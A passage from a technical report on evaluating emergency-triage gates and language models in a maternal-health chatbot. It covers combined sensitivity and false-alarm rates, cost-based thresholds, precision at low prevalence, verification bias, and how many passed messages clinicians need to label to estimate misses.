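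The overlap is probably larger when the gate is itself a language model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Written rules work very differently from a language model, so their mistakes may overlap less, which is an advantage. Nobody seems to have measured this overlap for emergency messages.

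By the same formula, a gate needs a sensitivity of (S − m) / (1 − m) to reach an overall target S. The table uses S = 95%.

| Share of the gate's misses that the later model catches | Gate sensitivity needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 0% (no later check) | 95% |

A developer improving the gate shouldn't treat the first column as fixed, because a better gate usually leaves the later model with harder cases, which lowers that model's share.

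### False alarms add up too

The same reasoning applies to ordinary messages. If the gate wrongly escalates a share *f* of them, and the later model wrongly escalates a share *h* of those that remain, the overall false-alarm rate is:

F = f + (1 − f) × h

According to *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, acting on an alarm from either of two tests raises the false-alarm rate, but never above the sum of their separate rates. For example, if a gate has a false-alarm rate of 2% and a later model has a rate of 5%, the combined rate is 6.9%, assuming their false alarms are independent.

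Two checks produce fewer false alarms in total when they wrongly flag the same harmless messages. But a second check can still add false alarms without catching any more emergencies. In the stool-test data of Fanshawe and colleagues, the first test wrongly flagged 129 of 1,299 people without cancer. The second wrongly flagged another 48 and found no additional cancers. Similarly, a gate could add only false alarms to a chatbot if the later model would have caught every emergency the gate catches.

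### Setting the threshold from the costs of errors

Suppose clinicians judge a missed emergency to be 50 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a message has a probability *p* of being an emergency, escalating it is the better choice when 50 × p is greater than 1 − p, which means when *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%. In general, the gate should escalate when:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

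A classifier's score is rarely a probability. A similarity score of 0.50 in MATRI doesn't mean that half of the messages with that score are emergencies. A developer can choose a threshold without probabilities by trying several on labelled messages and adding up the harm at each. The table shows this calculation for 10,000 invented messages, 200 of them emergencies, counting each false alarm as one unit of harm.

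| Threshold | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Harm if a miss counts as 10 | Harm if a miss counts as 50 | Harm if a miss counts as 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 1,960 | 2,060 | 2,460 | 3,960 |
| Medium | 20 | 784 | 984 | 1,784 | 4,784 |
| High | 50 | 98 | 598 | 2,598 | 10,098 |

If a miss counts as 50, the medium threshold does the least harm. If a later model catches four in five of the gate's misses, each miss does a fifth as much harm on average and counts as 10, so the high threshold does the least harm. (The later model's own false alarms add roughly similar amounts to all three totals.) This reduction in harm is the strongest justification for a gate that takes only clear cases, but it disappears if the later model is poor.

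The weight of 50 is a value judgement. Clinicians may find it easier to set if asked how many women they would send to hospital needlessly to avoid missing one who needed to go. The answer should differ between immediate and same-day cases, and between a city and a village four hours from a hospital. It also depends on who receives the alarm. In the jxnl.co design, escalated messages go to staff, so the guide treats a needless escalation as an operating cost with almost no clinical risk and advises escalating whenever the gate is uncertain. That advice doesn't apply to a gate that sends a frightening template straight to the patient.

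*CLARITY* (2025) describes a system for routing and triaging patients' chats whose developers made the opposite choice, setting the emergency detector's threshold to minimise false alarms. On 682 chats, each labelled by three physicians, the detector wrongly flagged only 2% of non-emergencies and had a precision of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.59. Those figures imply a sensitivity of about 0.50, so it missed about half of the emergencies. The threshold was 0.11, which sounds lenient, so the value of a threshold alone is a poor guide to how many emergencies a detector will catch. This setting could be sensible if a strong check followed, but it would be dangerous if the gate worked alone. The developers note that a lower threshold would suit emergency triage.

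A language model that answers in words also has a threshold, although nobody has set it as a number. In the psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the models that missed the fewest emergencies also overrated urgency the most. Applying a fixed relabelling to each chatbot's ratings improved accuracy without lowering its sensitivity to emergencies, and this still worked on newly written messages about the same cases. Chatbots therefore seem to differ partly in how cautious they are, which an operator can adjust afterwards.

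Developers can also train the gate to penalize some errors more heavily than others, as ECHO's did by giving missed unsafe messages a weight of 15. The result depends on how they apply the weight. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones found that a weight applied only at the start of training lost its effect after the first round. Spreading the weight over every round halved the false alarms at a detection rate of 91%.

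A single combined score doesn't show how often a system misses urgent messages. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, tested models on 300 questions that patients had sent to doctors online. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best average F1 across four levels of urgency, 0.475 against 0.404 for GPT-4o-mini. But of the messages that needed urgent or emergency care, GPT-4o-mini rated 98% as at least urgent, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated only 87% that way. An operator worried about missed emergencies might reasonably prefer GPT-4o-mini despite its lower F1.

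### What MATRI's benchmark measures

MATRI's partners wrote 150 patient profiles, and the English versions of the resulting messages give the figures that Jha and colleagues emphasise. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which behaves sensibly when a share is close to 0% or 100%. For an observed share *p* of *n* cases, the 95% interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

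| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 78 of 90 | 86.7% | 78% to 92% |
| Immediate emergencies caught | 43 of 45 | 95.6% | 85% to 99% |
| Same-day emergencies caught | 35 of 45 | 77.8% | 64% to 87% |
| Non-emergencies escalated | 9 of 60 | 15.0% | 8% to 26% |

The result for immediate emergencies is encouraging, but the interval is consistent with a system that misses one in seven of them. The intervals also account only for chance variation in which cases the partners wrote, not for the possibility that real messages are harder or easier than invented ones.

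These counts include every message escalated by either the gate or the later model, so they don't support Jha and colleagues' conclusion that "a simple low-latency routing step" recognises most cases needing escalation. The paper doesn't report the gate's own sensitivity, but the gate produced only 36 of the 87 English escalations. By the same reasoning as for the three languages together, its sensitivity in English was between 30% and 40%, and the later model caught about four in five of the emergencies the gate missed.

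With a later model at that level, the gate would have to catch about three-quarters of emergencies for the whole system to reach 95%. Alternatively, the later model could improve to about 92% with the gate unchanged. Since the test used GPT-4 Turbo, replacing the model is probably easier, though a developer would have to test the replacement on the same cases.

### Precision when emergencies are rare

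In the English test, 78 of 87 escalations were correct, a precision of 89.7%. But 60% of the test messages were emergencies. For prevalence π, sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f*, precision is:

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The table applies MATRI's measured rates to 10,000 messages.

| Prevalence | Emergencies caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5,200 | 600 | 89.7% |
| 15% | 1,300 | 1,275 | 50.5% |
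| 5% | 433 | 1,425 | 23.3% |
| 2% | 173 | 1,470 | 10.5% |
| 0.5% | 43 | 1,493 | 2.8% |

At 2% prevalence and a 15% false-alarm rate, about nine in ten people who received an emergency or same-day warning wouldn't need it. For half of the warnings to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1.8%. Specificity is therefore the more demanding requirement in a service with few emergencies, and it is hard to test with 60 ordinary messages. Even a system that raised no false alarms in those 60 could have a true false-alarm rate of 6%.

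Which row applies depends on the service. At Noora, where patients write to nurses, accepted emergencies make up about 15% of messages in the live figures from Jagga and colleagues. The share could be well below 2% for a chatbot that mostly answers questions about diet.

Nelson and colleagues used results from Verily's own dataset to project the precision of three crisis filters at a prevalence of 2%. OpenAI's moderation model had the highest projected precision at 0.895, followed by Verily's filter at 0.716 and NVIDIA's at 0.060. But OpenAI's model missed 58% of the crises in that dataset, so precision alone is a poor way to choose a filter. The projection also depends heavily on the ordinary messages in the test. Verily's filter raised far more false alarms on the second dataset, and those results would give it a precision of about 0.12 at 2% prevalence instead of 0.72. Nelson and colleagues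 conclude that even the best filters raise too many false alarms to work without human review when crises are rare.

### Four alarms in 781 messages

If MATRI's 15% false-alarm rate held for real messages, false alarms alone would have produced about 117 escalations among the 781 real questions. Even 8%, the bottom of the interval, would have produced more than 60. Only four questions received an emergency template. The benchmark clearly doesn't resemble this traffic, unless the review left out same-day replies, which can include a generated answer.

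MATRI's partners built the test profiles from combinations of symptoms, whereas a real message may mention no symptom, such as a question about iron-rich foods, and is then easy to let through. The false-alarm rate on real messages must therefore be far below 15%, so the precision of 10.5% is too low an estimate for this service.

These figures aren't enough to tell whether the chatbot also misses more real emergencies. It raised four correct alarms in 781 messages. If it caught 86.7% of the emergencies, there were only about five, a prevalence of 0.6%. If the prevalence was 2%, there were about 16, and the chatbot caught only a quarter of them.

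A low prevalence is plausible because the questions came from an earlier version of the service, which invited users to type them but couldn't answer. Anyone who had noticed this had little reason to report an emergency there. A chatbot that does answer may attract more emergencies, and Jha and colleagues acknowledge that its users may ask different questions.

Real messages may also contain less information than test cases, which makes emergencies harder to recognise. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a test in which OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, underestimated the urgency of 25% of emergencies when the message described only symptoms. It underestimated none when the message also included objective clinical data.

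### Why checking the alarms can't reveal misses

Experts reviewed MATRI's 17 template replies, so they could find false alarms. They didn't review the 764 messages that received ordinary answers, so they couldn't find emergencies that the chatbot had treated as routine. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a study will overestimate sensitivity if only patients with a positive result get the definitive test, because it finds too few of the misses. If nobody checks the negatives, every test appears to have a sensitivity of 100%.

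Checking a few negatives helps less than one might expect. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of a scan for cancer in 500 people:

1. The scan is abnormal in 100 people. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of the 75 have cancer.
2. The scan is normal in 400 people. Only 40 of these have a biopsy, and five of the 40 have cancer.
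3. Counting only people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.
4. But the biopsies suggest that about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans have cancer, and so do about 50 of the 400 with normal scans. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

A single patient can move the corrected figure by ten points or more, because each person with a normal scan who had a biopsy represents nine others who didn't. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the figure would have been 77%. With one cancer it would have been 87%, and with none, 100%. In a chatbot that passes thousands of messages, each labelled message may represent many more.

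Reports from staff, such as Noora's nurses, don't solve the problem, because they include only the misses that somebody noticed.

### Recording each stage

A useful log records what every stage did with a message, as well as the reply the patient received. For the gate, it should include the life stage it assumed, the rule that matched, any match the negation guard cancelled, and the similarity score. For the later model, it should include the urgency label, the retrieved passages, and the model version. Without separate records, an operator can't tell whether a change in sensitivity came from the gate or the model.

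The program should also run the later model on messages that the gate has stopped, without sending its answer. This takes little extra computing because the gate stops few messages. Clinicians can then sort the confirmed emergencies by whether both stages caught them, only the gate did, only the later model did, or neither did. The emergencies that only the gate caught are its contribution. If there are none for months, the gate is saving a few seconds but not catching anyone the model would have missed.

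jxnl.co recommends a trial before launch in which the system records its decisions and suggests replies while people remain in charge. Such a trial also yields real messages for the first round of labelling, before a mistake can reach a patient.

### How many passed messages to label

The operator needs a random sample of the messages that both stages let through. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 messages in a month and escalates 300. Clinicians read all 300 and confirm 180 emergencies. For its sensitivity to be at least 90%, the chatbot can have missed at most 20 emergencies among the other 9,700 messages, a rate *q* of about 0.2%.

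If the true rate of emergencies among passed messages is *q*, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/q. To be 95% confident that the sensitivity is at least 90%, the clinicians would have to label about 1,450 passed messages and find no emergencies. At half a minute each, this would take about 12 hours.

A good chatbot could easily fail this test. If its true sensitivity was 95%, the operator would still have a 76% chance of finding at least one missed emergency among the 1,450 messages. A plan that allows one miss needs about 2,300 messages, and the operator should choose the number before starting.

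When the sample does contain misses, the operator can estimate sensitivity by scaling them up:

confirmed emergencies / (confirmed emergencies + passed messages × misses in sample / sample size)

Three misses in a sample of 1,500 would suggest about 19 misses among the 9,700, and a sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% interval from about 76% to 98%. That interval is still wide, but reviewing only the alarms would give no estimate of sensitivity. The same labels also give the gate's own sensitivity. If the gate caught 70 of the 180 confirmed emergencies, its sensitivity was about 35% (70 of 199, counting the estimated misses).

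Suspicious messages, such as those with cancelled matches or scores just below the threshold, are useful for improving the rules, but they aren't typical, so the operator can't treat them as part of the random sample. The operator can instead label all the suspicious messages and a random sample of the rest, then scale up only the counts from the sample. The sample still has to be large. If 9,000 messages look ordinary and a random sample of 1,000 of them contains no emergencies, the 9,000 could still contain about 27.

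The rarity of emergencies also limits tests built from public data. Zhou and Li used keywords to pick out likely emergencies from 110,163 messages, yet only 26 of their 300 test messages were emergencies. The best models sent 17 of the 26 to emergency care, a sensitivity of 65% with a confidence interval from 46% to 85%. Four models rated none of the 26 two or more urgency levels too low. The paper reports an interval of 0% to 0% for these failures because its method resamples the observed cases, which included none. Wilson's method gives an upper limit of 13%, and Zhou and Li warn that the zero doesn't guarantee safety.

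### Who should label them

Clinicians should see what the patient wrote and the record available at the time, but not the chatbot's decision, which could influence them. Mixing escalated and passed messages in one batch makes the decision harder to guess.

When misses are rare, small labelling errors can badly distort their count. If a clinician wrongly marks 1% of ordinary messages as emergencies, a sample of 1,450 will contain about 14 false misses, far more than the roughly three real ones expected at 90% sensitivity. A second clinician should therefore review every apparent miss independently, and a third should settle disagreements. The first clinician may also overlook real emergencies, so a second should reread some of the messages the first considered routine.

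Using a language model as the labeller is risky. Zhou and Li had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label their 300 test messages, then changed 114 of the labels. Relying on agreement between two models is also unsafe. When two of the tested models agreed that a message needed urgent review, they were right only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may label better, but one that resembles the chatbot's own model is likely to miss the same emergencies the chatbot does, which are the ones the sample is meant to find.

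### Retesting after a change

Checking a rule change takes much less labelling than a full audit. The developer can run the old and new versions of the gate on last month's 10,000 messages and compare their decisions. If a new rule for haemorrhage changes 40 decisions, clinicians need to read only those 40 messages to learn how many more emergencies the gate catches and how many more false alarms it raises. The other 9,960 messages get the same result from both versions, so any emergencies missed among them don't affect the comparison. The later model's recorded labels show how many of the newly caught emergencies that model had already found.

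The message that prompted a new rule belongs in the set of old messages that the developer reruns, but it isn't evidence of accuracy, because the rule is certain to catch it. Accuracy has to be measured on messages that nobody used to write the rules or choose the threshold.

A new language model, encoder or translation step can change decisions throughout the system, and so can a move to a new region or language. The operator needs a fresh random sample after any of these changes. An operator who can't label 1,450 messages at once can label about 120 a week for three months and combine the results, as long as the chatbot and its users stay much the same during that time.
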